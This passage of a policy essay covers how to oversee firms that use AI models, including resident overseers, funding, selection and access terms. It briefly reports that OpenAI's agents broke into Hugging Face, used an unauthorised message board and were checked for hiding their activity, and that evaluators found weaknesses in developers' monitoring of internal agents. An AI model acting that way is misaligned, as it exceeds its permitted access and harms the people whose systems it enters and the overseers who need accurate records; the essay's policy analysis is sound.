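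The resulting recommendations appeared in November. The Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for mandatory independent oversight at every stage of training, development and deployment, but does not explicitly require a resident evaluator. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the plan would have the state license the verifiers and receive their findings unredacted. Wiblin, who supports the plan, adds that companies would have to prove compliance, and that a court could forbid further model development until they did.

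CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also lists a recommendation to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which may matter more for contractor teams. If legislators define "contractors" to include the staff of outside firms, an engineer at Larkfield could report the founder with some legal protection. The legislature, which returns on 7 December, still has to pass the plan. A law passed next year would by default take effect in January 2028, according to Wiblin, although an urgency measure or a special session could bring it forward.

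In the European Union, the AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and the Code of Practice (2025) gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified one. Under European Commission guidance, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider once the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. A contractor can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that, and so would normally stay outside the rules.

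The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the federal proposal most relevant to contractors. It was introduced on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In mid-September it was still in committee, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

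Under the bill, large developers would need an annual independent audit. The auditor would have to examine whether the developer had put senior people in charge of making its employees and contractors follow its safety framework. The very largest developers would also need continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months. The developer would have to give the verifier access to records, staff and systems, but it cannot give the verifier a contractor's files unless its contract with the contractor allows it. The verifier would have to report any serious limit on access, so the government would at least learn of a contractor's refusal.

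The bill also treats contractors differently according to what they do with a model. Before deploying a new model, a developer would have to publish a report on its risks. Giving the model to a third party mainly to evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a developer could give an unreleased model to Irregular without publishing the report. Larkfield uses its model to attack clients' networks, so giving it a new model would seem to count as deployment. The exemption makes sense because developers should test models before release, but it means that a testing firm could receive the most dangerous version of a model before the public report is due.

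A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when it learned enough to believe that one had happened. The deadline would not require a contractor to tell the developer about an incident. Only a notification clause in the contract would do that. Without one, if Larkfield's founder kept an accident quiet for three months, the developer's 72 hours might not start until the fourth month.

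Emergency orders would apply directly to contractors. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them to defy it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. A founder's sale of one hospital's weaknesses to a criminal would probably not meet that threshold.

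The bill would also stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers, which would weaken the Illinois and California schemes. Its definition of a developer leaves out firms that only deploy models, so a state could apparently still require an overseer at a firm like Larkfield. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override state AI laws in its current session.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier developers, require outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". A rule covering only developers' own premises would give them a reason to move awkward work to contractors. Legislators could prevent this by requiring anyone who receives a model without safeguards to accept an overseer.

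### Private verifiers, government inspectors or an industry body

Someone also has to decide what kind of organisation should employ the overseer. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, favours private evaluators such as METR. They would work permanently inside AI companies, read internal messages, talk to staff and be able to contact the government directly. Leicht argues that the government lacks the necessary expertise and that its departments are still fighting over who runs AI policy. Leicht also argues that safety staff would talk more freely to evaluators they know, and that embedding government officials in private companies would be too intrusive.

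The main objection is that private evaluators need the companies' goodwill. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators feel they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. A METR employee told a state hearing of "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters. Leicht replies that evaluators can be tougher once the government makes evaluation compulsory, but accepts that friendship would still bias them and that the government would have to oversee them.

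The objection is somewhat weaker for contractor teams. If the developer chooses the inspectorate and writes it into the contract, Larkfield cannot decide whether to invite it back. But who pays the inspectorate matters as much as who employs the overseer, because the inspectorate would still have a reason to please the developer, which might prefer to keep a scandal at Larkfield out of the news.

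Government inspectors do not need an invitation, and the law can give them powers that no contract can, such as compelling testimony. A government can also keep staff in suppliers' plants for decades, as DCMA has done. The US government has some technical capacity too. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST, its parent institute, and developers often give it models with reduced or no safeguards.

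A government agency would face difficulties with pay and politics as an overseer. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year and argues that Congress will not pay civil servants that much. Thomas adds that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any agency's attitude will follow the party in power. The pay problem is probably smaller at a contractor than at a frontier developer, because an experienced investigator who can consult a specialist could do much of the overseer's work at Larkfield.

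The political problem is harder to solve. Published standards would help, because outsiders could then tell whether inspectors were treating a company unfairly. In August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting advanced models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

Thomas prefers an industry body under government supervision, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Developers would have to join. The body would write rules, examine its members and punish violations, and a government agency would approve the rules and hear appeals. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so that no single developer could threaten its budget. Google and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, have proposed similar bodies, and the Treasury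 Secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly helped develop another.

Critics expect the industry to capture such a body. To prevent this, Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors to 10 from the industry, and would let the supervising agency write a rule itself if the body failed to. Developers would also want the body to examine their rivals. These safeguards are reasonable in principle, but Leicht reports that many observers expect the idea to fail or to produce a body with little power to enforce its rules.

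In Thomas's design, the body would have no direct authority over Larkfield, because membership depends on having a model trained with a very large amount of computing power. But it could forbid its members to supply a model without safeguards to any firm whose contract does not allow an overseer. Larkfield's founder could not then escape the overseer by switching to another member's model.

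## Choosing, paying and protecting the overseers

A contract can make Larkfield, the invented security-testing firm, admit an overseer, but its founder will still try to influence who comes and how they behave. A founder who chooses the overseer will probably pick someone lenient, and one who pays the overseer can hint that next year's fee depends on reporting few problems. Someone has to decide who selects the overseer, who pays them, who can remove them and where they may work next. That could be the contractor, the delegating body, a fund that several developers pay into, or a public body. The best evidence on selection and payment comes from factories in India.

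### The Gujarat audit experiment

The state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Traditionally the factory chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested an alternative over two years at 473 plants, randomly assigning about half to the new arrangement and leaving the rest under the old one.

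In the new arrangement, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. Every auditor received the same fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they reported. Independent engineers then visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings closely matched the back-checks.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 percent actually did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between plants, averaged over air and water pollutants. Most of the reduction came from the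 dirtiest plants.

Some auditors worked under both arrangements and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The experiment cannot show which change produced the results, because every plant in the new arrangement got random assignment, pooled pay and back-checks together. Back-checks alone might have scared auditors into reporting honestly, or they might have achieved little while the plant could still dismiss an auditor who told the truth. Pay for accuracy started a year after the other changes, but its effect is also hard to isolate, because by then auditors had had a year to learn that the back-checks were real. Separating the effects would have required far more plants, divided into several groups with a different combination of changes in each.

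An inspectorate that wants the Gujarat result should therefore copy the whole package where it can, though some of it will be hard to copy for AI. A second engineer can check a chimney reading within days. An overseer at Larkfield can also check some things, such as whether a client signed a letter of permission. But nobody can go back and check a hint from the founder that staff should keep an accident quiet. Paying overseers for accuracy on the checkable items might lead them to neglect the rest, so a flat salary looks safer.

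Gujarat's auditors also visited each plant for only a few days a year. The experiment shows that changing auditors' incentives can overcome commercial pressure, but it provides little evidence about overseers who spend every day with the staff. The plants probably cut their emissions because they feared the regulator, which could close them down. Similarly, honest reports about Larkfield would change little if the developer never suspended anyone.

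### Who selects the overseer

The Gujarat case and the credit-rating industry both give good reason not to let contractors choose their overseers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits might repeat this mistake.

The delegating body is a better choice, since it bears some of the blame if the contractor misuses the model. But it may not want an overseer who finds embarrassing faults in the model. Developers currently choose their own reviewers, which worries some of the experts in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body that audits the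 auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

A pooled inspectorate could serve several developers and assign overseers at random, as in Gujarat. A public body could do the same without depending on developers to remain members, though the politicians in charge of it might want a say in who inspects a company they favour.

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of candidates, but the world has only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations, according to Andrew Freedman of the policy group Fathom, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funding. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British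 government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess.

Drawing an overseer by lot from even three candidates helps, because Larkfield's founder would have to win over all three in advance to be sure of a friendly overseer. The inspectorate can also widen the pool by recruiting fraud investigators and former bank examiners, with an AI specialist on call.

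### Should the contractor have a veto?

Larkfield may have good reasons to object to a particular overseer. An overseer would see the unrepaired weaknesses of banks and hospitals, and one who sold this information could do as much harm as a dishonest founder. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has long faced the same problem.

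Under the agency's standard agreement, its director general sends the state the name, nationality, qualifications and grade of each proposed inspector. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse. If it refuses, the agency must propose someone else. The state can also object later to an inspector it has accepted. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's board. Under the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that many states have also accepted, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months.

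States have reason to want this power. In the 1990s, American intelligence services used a separate United Nations inspection mission in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. A state that could not reject individual inspectors might not allow inspections at all.

But a state can also use its veto to remove the most knowledgeable inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, who the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said were about a third of its most experienced core group there. The agreement allowed this, and inspections continued with less experienced people. This is harder to punish than refusing entry, because the state can say that it is still cooperating.

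Larkfield should therefore be able to object to a candidate but not make the final decision. The contract could list acceptable grounds, such as a financial interest in a rival or a failed security check, and require the inspectorate to rule on each objection within a few days. Disliking an overseer's previous report should not be a ground. If the founder objects to one candidate after another, the inspectorate should tell the developer, because the pattern may be a warning sign.

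### Who pays

AI evaluators in 2026 rely on a mix of donations, fees, investment and government money. METR has grown fastest among the nonprofits. CNBC (2026) reports that in August it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. When OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, METR took no payment.

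METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. But developers let it use their models for free. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on the assessment had close friends or relatives at the companies.

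Evaluators who refuse payment still need developers to give them access. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research, the other nonprofit in the OpenAI investigation, edited their report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But the two groups, which were unpaid, acknowledged that a fear of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators had influenced some of their judgements.

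Donors can also raise doubts about an overseer's independence. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports criticism of METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, and of its staff's past jobs at AI companies. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, has questioned its ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. A contractor or politician who dislikes a METR report can cite these criticisms, though none of them shows that METR has softened a finding.

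Other evaluators take companies' money. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, asks some for-profit clients to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. It discloses which clients pay and refuses funding that depends on the results. Vals AI, a for-profit firm that builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reports. Its investors will presumably want it to keep growing, which is easier if its customers are satisfied.

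Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to place evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, inside Anthropic. Accenture has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found no mention of the possible conflict of interest in either company's press releases. A harsh report could endanger a business relationship far larger than the evaluation, even if the evaluator is honest.

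Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and Siegel-Singh proposes a pool funded by both companies and governments. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading developers create a common fund, with the first money coming through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

A funding pool helps only if its members cannot influence how it is used. If Larkfield's developer supplied half the money and could leave at any time, the inspectorate would have nearly as much reason to please the developer as if it were paid directly. Members should commit to several years of contributions, fixed by a formula, and someone else should decide how to spend them. Tax revenue would avoid dependence on members, but a legislature could still cut the inspectorate's budget.

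The original source of the money matters less. Larkfield could even pay the full cost of its own overseer, as long as it had to pay a sum fixed in advance to a fund that chose the overseer and would pay the overseer the same amount after an unfavorable report.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

In September the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for placing evaluators inside AI companies. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter asks developers to admit more than one evaluation group and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff. It also says evaluators should have full editorial control of their findings, be protected from retaliation, and disclose and manage conflicts of interest. According to a summary by Charnock and colleagues, evaluators should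 also avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on what they find.

Developers have met some of these conditions for some evaluators. Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, desks and access close to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, although it can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data. METR is the only evaluator on these terms. SecureBio and others on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Accenture's promotional deal seems hard to reconcile with the condition on commercial ties, though much depends on which ties count as significant.

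The forum's older standard for ordinary model tests, AEF-1, shows how little a voluntary rule can do for an evaluator with no bargaining power. It advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to test its Astra model before release, and SecureBio got four. SecureBio cut back its assessment and, as the standard requires, disclosed the shortfall. The disclosure let readers judge how much to rely on the result, but OpenAI still released the model after a four-day test.

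These conditions concern developers. To apply them to Larkfield, the developer would have to copy them, including the ban on payment by results, into the contract. The ban should also cover rewards for finding faults, because an overseer paid per fault has a reason to invent or exaggerate faults.

### Who can remove the overseer

The right to choose overseers means little if the contractor's founder can dismiss an unwelcome one. The contractor's only power of removal should be to ask an overseer to leave the building in an emergency, such as when the overseer is caught copying client data. A replacement should arrive the same day.

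The delegating body needs more influence because it answers for the model, but it could be tempted to remove an overseer just before an awkward report. It should be able to complain to the inspectorate and receive a written decision. Employment by a public body doesn't guarantee an overseer's protection. American presidents have dismissed inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside government departments, despite laws meant to protect them.

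That leaves the inspectorate to remove overseers, but it can also be wrong or under pressure. It should be able to remove an overseer only for written reasons, such as a security breach or poor work that a back-check has confirmed. Someone outside the overseer's chain of command should approve the decision. Any unfinished findings should pass to the successor so that they aren't dropped when the overseer leaves.

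A founder can also make an overseer ineffective without dismissing them. Reuters reports that developers and evaluators are discussing measures that include having company employees watch embedded teams as they work. This might protect trade secrets, but few engineers would confide in an overseer while a company employee was watching. At Larkfield, a log of the files the overseer opens would be a better safeguard, and the inspectorate should hold it.

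The threat of a lawsuit can also silence an overseer. Charnock and colleagues suggest a contractual safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. They also suggest preserving evaluators' rights as whistleblowers. The inspectorate should pay for the overseer's legal defence, since the overseer cannot rely on Larkfield's founder to keep a promise during a dispute.

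The people who talk to the overseer also need protection, because even a well-protected overseer may learn nothing if staff think talking is dangerous. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders.

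### Where the overseer may work next

A good overseer at Larkfield would learn a lot about security testing, and Larkfield or a rival might want to hire them. American banking law restricts similar moves with a cooling-off period. A senior examiner who had main responsibility for a bank for at least two of their last 12 months in government may not take paid work from that bank for a year after leaving. The law does not stop them from joining a different bank immediately. An examiner who breaks the rule can be fined up to $250,000 or banned from banking for up to five years.

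Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so that people also have to wait before auditing a former employer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that cooling-off periods also cover the competitors of an assessed developer, but warn that such periods could make recruitment harder. They consider a blanket ban on evaluators with past ties to AI companies impractical because few people have the necessary skills.

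The case for making overseers wait a long time before taking an industry job depends on whether the prospect of such a job makes them more lenient. Researchers have found evidence that examiners may go easy on a future employer, but also that they may work harder to show off expertise the industry will pay for.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Those patents also seemed to be of lower quality. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) similarly found that credit analysts inflated their future employers' ratings shortly before joining them.

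By contrast, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) covers 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, and 284 civil cases. It found that lawyers who later left for private law firms tended to have pursued their cases more aggressively, though some lawyers in Washington showed signs of the opposite. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more bank regulators left for industry when enforcement was strict. That fits the idea that strict enforcement makes regulators' knowledge more valuable, and is hard to explain if banks reward leniency.

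These studies compare people who chose their own careers, so they cannot establish causation. Publicity may explain the difference between lawyers and patent examiners. Lawyers win or lose in open court, where future employers can see their skill, and the law firm that hires them is usually not the defendant. But when a patent examiner does an applicant a favour, hardly anyone else will notice.

An overseer at Larkfield is more like the patent examiner, because the work is confidential and the overseer's likely next employer is Larkfield, the firm under inspection. A cooling-off period before overseers can work for Larkfield is therefore worthwhile. Wider bans seem less useful while there are so few overseers, and a good reputation could provide some of the same protection. If the inspectorate published how well each overseer's work held up in back-checks, honest overseers could show that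 record to other employers.

### An appointment and payment scheme for Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's developer and several rivals set up an inspectorate with a shared fund. Each commits to contribute for five years, with the amount based on how many sessions its contractors run. The developers have a minority of seats on the board and no say in individual appointments.

The inspectorate lists everyone qualified to oversee Larkfield, removes anyone who has worked for Larkfield or its developer in the past year, and draws one of the remaining names at random. Larkfield and the developer each have five working days to object on grounds listed in the contract, and the inspectorate rules on any objection. If fewer than three names remain, drawing at random makes little difference, so the inspectorate should borrow candidates from another body or bring in an investigator from another field.

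The overseer receives a fixed salary. Each month a second inspector, also drawn by lot, repeats about a tenth of the overseer's checks without knowing the original results. The second inspector might ring the same clients, reread the same letters of permission and compare the dates on which Larkfield reported weaknesses. The inspectorate could also occasionally send Larkfield a fake client to see whether the overseer notices. It should discuss a single missed fault with the overseer, and open an investigation if repeated misses all favour Larkfield.

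For a year after leaving, an overseer may not work for Larkfield, its founder's other companies or the developer. If the overseer cannot find other suitable work during that year, the fund pays half their salary. Overseers must immediately report any job offer from these organisations, even an informal one.

The costs below are invented, like Larkfield, and only indicate the scale.

| Item | Illustrative cost per year |
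|---|---|
| Overseer's salary of $200,000, plus overheads | $300,000 |
| AI specialist, 20 days at $4,000 | $80,000 |
| Back-checks, 25 days at $1,600 | $40,000 |
| Reserve for half pay after leaving, spread over a two-year posting | $50,000 |
| Conflict checks, legal cover and running the fund | $40,000 |
| Total | $510,000 |

Larkfield does about 360 jobs a year, so the overseer would add roughly $1,400 to the cost of each, or about 7 percent of the price of a $20,000 test. The developer could pass this cost on to Larkfield as a fixed surcharge, which Larkfield would owe regardless of how many faults the overseer found.

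Twenty such placements would cost about $10 million a year, or a seventh of what METR raised in six months. Finding the people would be harder than raising the money, because twenty full-time overseers and their specialists and back-checkers would add up to more than half as many people as METR employs. The back-checks would also be worthless if all these people were old friends.

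## What the overseer may see, attend and stop

An overseer whom Larkfield's founder can neither choose nor dismiss will still learn little if the founder controls what they see. The contract should therefore specify which systems the overseer can open, whom they can question, which meetings they can attend and whether they can stop work. AI developers and evaluators have been negotiating similar terms since early 2026, but their arrangements all concern developers' own offices, so only some of the terms suit a contractor.

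### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. The visit was a one-off, with only a tentative plan for another. METR was also running a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered a long questionnaire. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish.

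OpenAI invited outside investigators after its models broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits in July and August. They had planned on two days. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had received and whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

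The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data, and OpenAI supplied more several times. They could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer access either. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms.

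Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the investigators but criticised these terms. One argued that no other industry would call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the investigators back. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let them return twice when the original access proved too limited. Both points are fair, because OpenAI was generous with data but the investigators had no right to any of it.

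The longer-term arrangement, announced on 15 October, put six METR employees inside Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. If Anthropic requires a redaction in one of METR's reports, METR can publicly question the redaction without revealing the redacted material. UA.News adds that Anthropic is encouraging staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

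Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights but adds employee-like access. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards.

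Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. That may prevent some honest mistakes, but an evaluator hoping to move up a tier has a reason to be agreeable while Anthropic can block its reports. Setting a fixed date for ending the approval requirement would reduce that pressure.

OpenAI has also promised employee-like access. METR's *Updates* lists a 22 October report on a three-week visit in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents. This visit also had a set task, and OpenAI does not yet appear to have a standing arrangement like Anthropic's. The three-week exercises at both companies found weaknesses in their monitoring.

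METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. The employee-level arrangement is less than two months old, so it is too early to judge whether it makes METR's reports more critical or more accurate.

### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a company like Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Krell objects to Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners because large banks have teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, incident reports and test results while also designing its own tests.

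Six people cannot check everything in a company with thousands of employees, but they can learn a good deal from a sample if they choose it themselves and publish what they left out. Sixty people might learn less if Anthropic steered them towards its best-run teams. The arrangement can also grow. In about seven months, it has gone from one person for three weeks to six people with ongoing access.

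Further growth will be harder because this one placement uses more than a tenth of METR's full-time staff, and other developers may soon want the same people. Krell suggests judging Anthropic by whether the number of embedded researchers rises as its models become more capable. That is a good test because outsiders can apply it easily.

A small contractor is much easier to cover. Larkfield would have one overseer for 40 staff. At that ratio, METR's six people could cover a company of 240 staff.

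### Systems, people and documents

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divided outside evaluators' access into three parts: the model itself, information about it and time to study it. Evaluators who work inside a company can also observe the people who use the model. In a later paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend combining access to systems, people and documents because none of these is enough alone.

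With access to systems, the overseer can check whether a safeguard works. Larkfield may have recorded that its gateway blocks unapproved addresses, and the overseer can check this by trying to reach a harmless test address that is not on the approved list. Testing a whole process also reveals faults between its parts, such as an alert that goes to someone who has left the firm. However, this access lets outsiders see the host's sensitive designs, and their tests may set off alarms or interrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues suggest labelling evaluators' activity so that staff can filter out the resulting alerts. But a label would also show a dishonest leader which activity to handle properly, so the overseer should run some tests without one and tell only the inspectorate and the developer's security team beforehand.

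An engineer might show the overseer practices that nobody wrote down, such as how a job really starts and which step everyone skips when a client is in a hurry. In meetings, the overseer can see whether managers follow the written process when they decide to accept a risk. Larkfield's overseer should be able to attend the meetings where staff plan jobs, review accidents and decide when to tell a client about a weakness. The overseer has little reason to attend meetings about salaries, and the founder should be able to talk to a lawyer in private.

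Interviews and demonstrations take up staff time, and people may reveal secrets that have nothing to do with the inspection. They may also censor themselves or move awkward conversations somewhere the overseer cannot observe. For example, a founder could make the real decisions over dinner and then hold a planning meeting for the overseer to attend. The overseer can look for decisions that no meeting or message explains and ask how they were made.

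Documents are quick to read and can show how a company reached its claims. For example, a report that a safeguard stopped every attack may reveal that the company tried only weak attacks. But documents are the easiest evidence for a host to select or tidy up. Sharing them can also create legal risks, even for an honest host. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. A company may fear that anything it gives an overseer will end up in a lawsuit, and its lawyers may take weeks to prepare a file.

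The OpenAI investigation shows how these sources can check one another. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that these were incomplete, it supplied 1,196, some of them repeats. It found these with a simple search for agents that had used an unauthorised message board. Wijk and colleagues then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI's researchers also explained how the company had assembled the data.

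Both sets of records came from OpenAI, so this check might not have caught someone who had altered both to match. But that would have taken much more work than leaving out some transcripts. An overseer at Larkfield could run a similar check by drawing 20 job numbers at random from the invoices and asking to see the sessions, the permission letter and the engineer for each.

Charnock and colleagues also recommend that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work. This is a sensible minimum, but it would not have helped with OpenAI's locked model, because no researcher there could use the model either. It would also be unclear how to apply the rule at Larkfield, where the founder may be the only person who assesses risks. Larkfield would benefit more from another of their recommendations, that a host grant requests for relevant information by default and give the evaluator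 a specific reason for any refusal. The overseer can then send the inspectorate a list of refusals and reasons.

Their minimum list of subjects needs changing too. They want evaluators at developers to examine how internal agents are monitored, the agents' permissions and security controls, and whether models behave as intended throughout training and use. Larkfield trains no models, so its overseer can leave most questions about training to the developer. Fake clients and the sale of clients' weaknesses matter more at Larkfield, but the list includes neither.

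### Keeping secrets without letting the host steer

Hosts have good reason to worry about whether an overseer can keep their secrets safe. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. But an evaluator that works with several developers would be an attractive target, and so would an inspectorate with files on dozens of contractors.

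According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR collects logs from most of its systems in one place and searches them for signs of a hijacked account or unauthorised access to data. Alerts unresolved after 12 hours automatically go to someone else. METR also reviews who has access to what, and has its security tested or audited at least once a year. A new inspectorate should have similar precautions before it places anyone at Larkfield, because its overseers will know about unrepaired weaknesses in hospitals.

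A host can also set its own limits. Under least-privilege access, each person can open only what their task requires. The European Central Bank's inspectors get read-only access to a bank's systems and a lockable room to work in. In American patent cases, experts may have to read the other side's source code on a secured computer at the offices of that side's lawyers. They cannot take copies away, and someone logs every visit. These rules can make a host more willing to grant broad access, because it can let an overseer read almost anything if copies cannot leave the building.

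The same rules can let the host steer the inspection. If the host issues the overseer's laptop, it can usually see which files the overseer opens and perhaps read their notes. METR's team uses Anthropic's laptops, which is tolerable if the main danger is a mistake that Anthropic wants to find. The same arrangement would be a serious flaw at Larkfield, because the founder might learn of a suspicion in time to delete the evidence. The overseer should read Larkfield's files on Larkfield's machines but write notes on a laptop the inspectorate controls.

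Least privilege has a similar weakness, because someone has to decide what the task requires. If the founder decides, the overseer may lose access just as an unexpected lead turns up. The contract should grant access to whole categories of records and let the inspectorate rule on anything outside them.

Some hosts will want to screen notes before they leave the building. At Larkfield, an inspectorate employee who does not work on the case could remove passwords and patients' details. If the founder insists on helping to screen the notes, the overseer should first place a sealed copy with an independent lawyer, so that the inspectorate can later see what the founder removed.

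The effect of a non-disclosure agreement, a promise to keep information confidential, also depends on how it defines "confidential". Reuters saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If a host can call anything confidential, it can use such an agreement to block any publication. Limiting the definition to a short list, such as passwords, customer data and unrepaired weaknesses, would protect most of the information that needs protection. The agreement should state that the overseer may give the inspectorate everything and may report crimes to the authorities.

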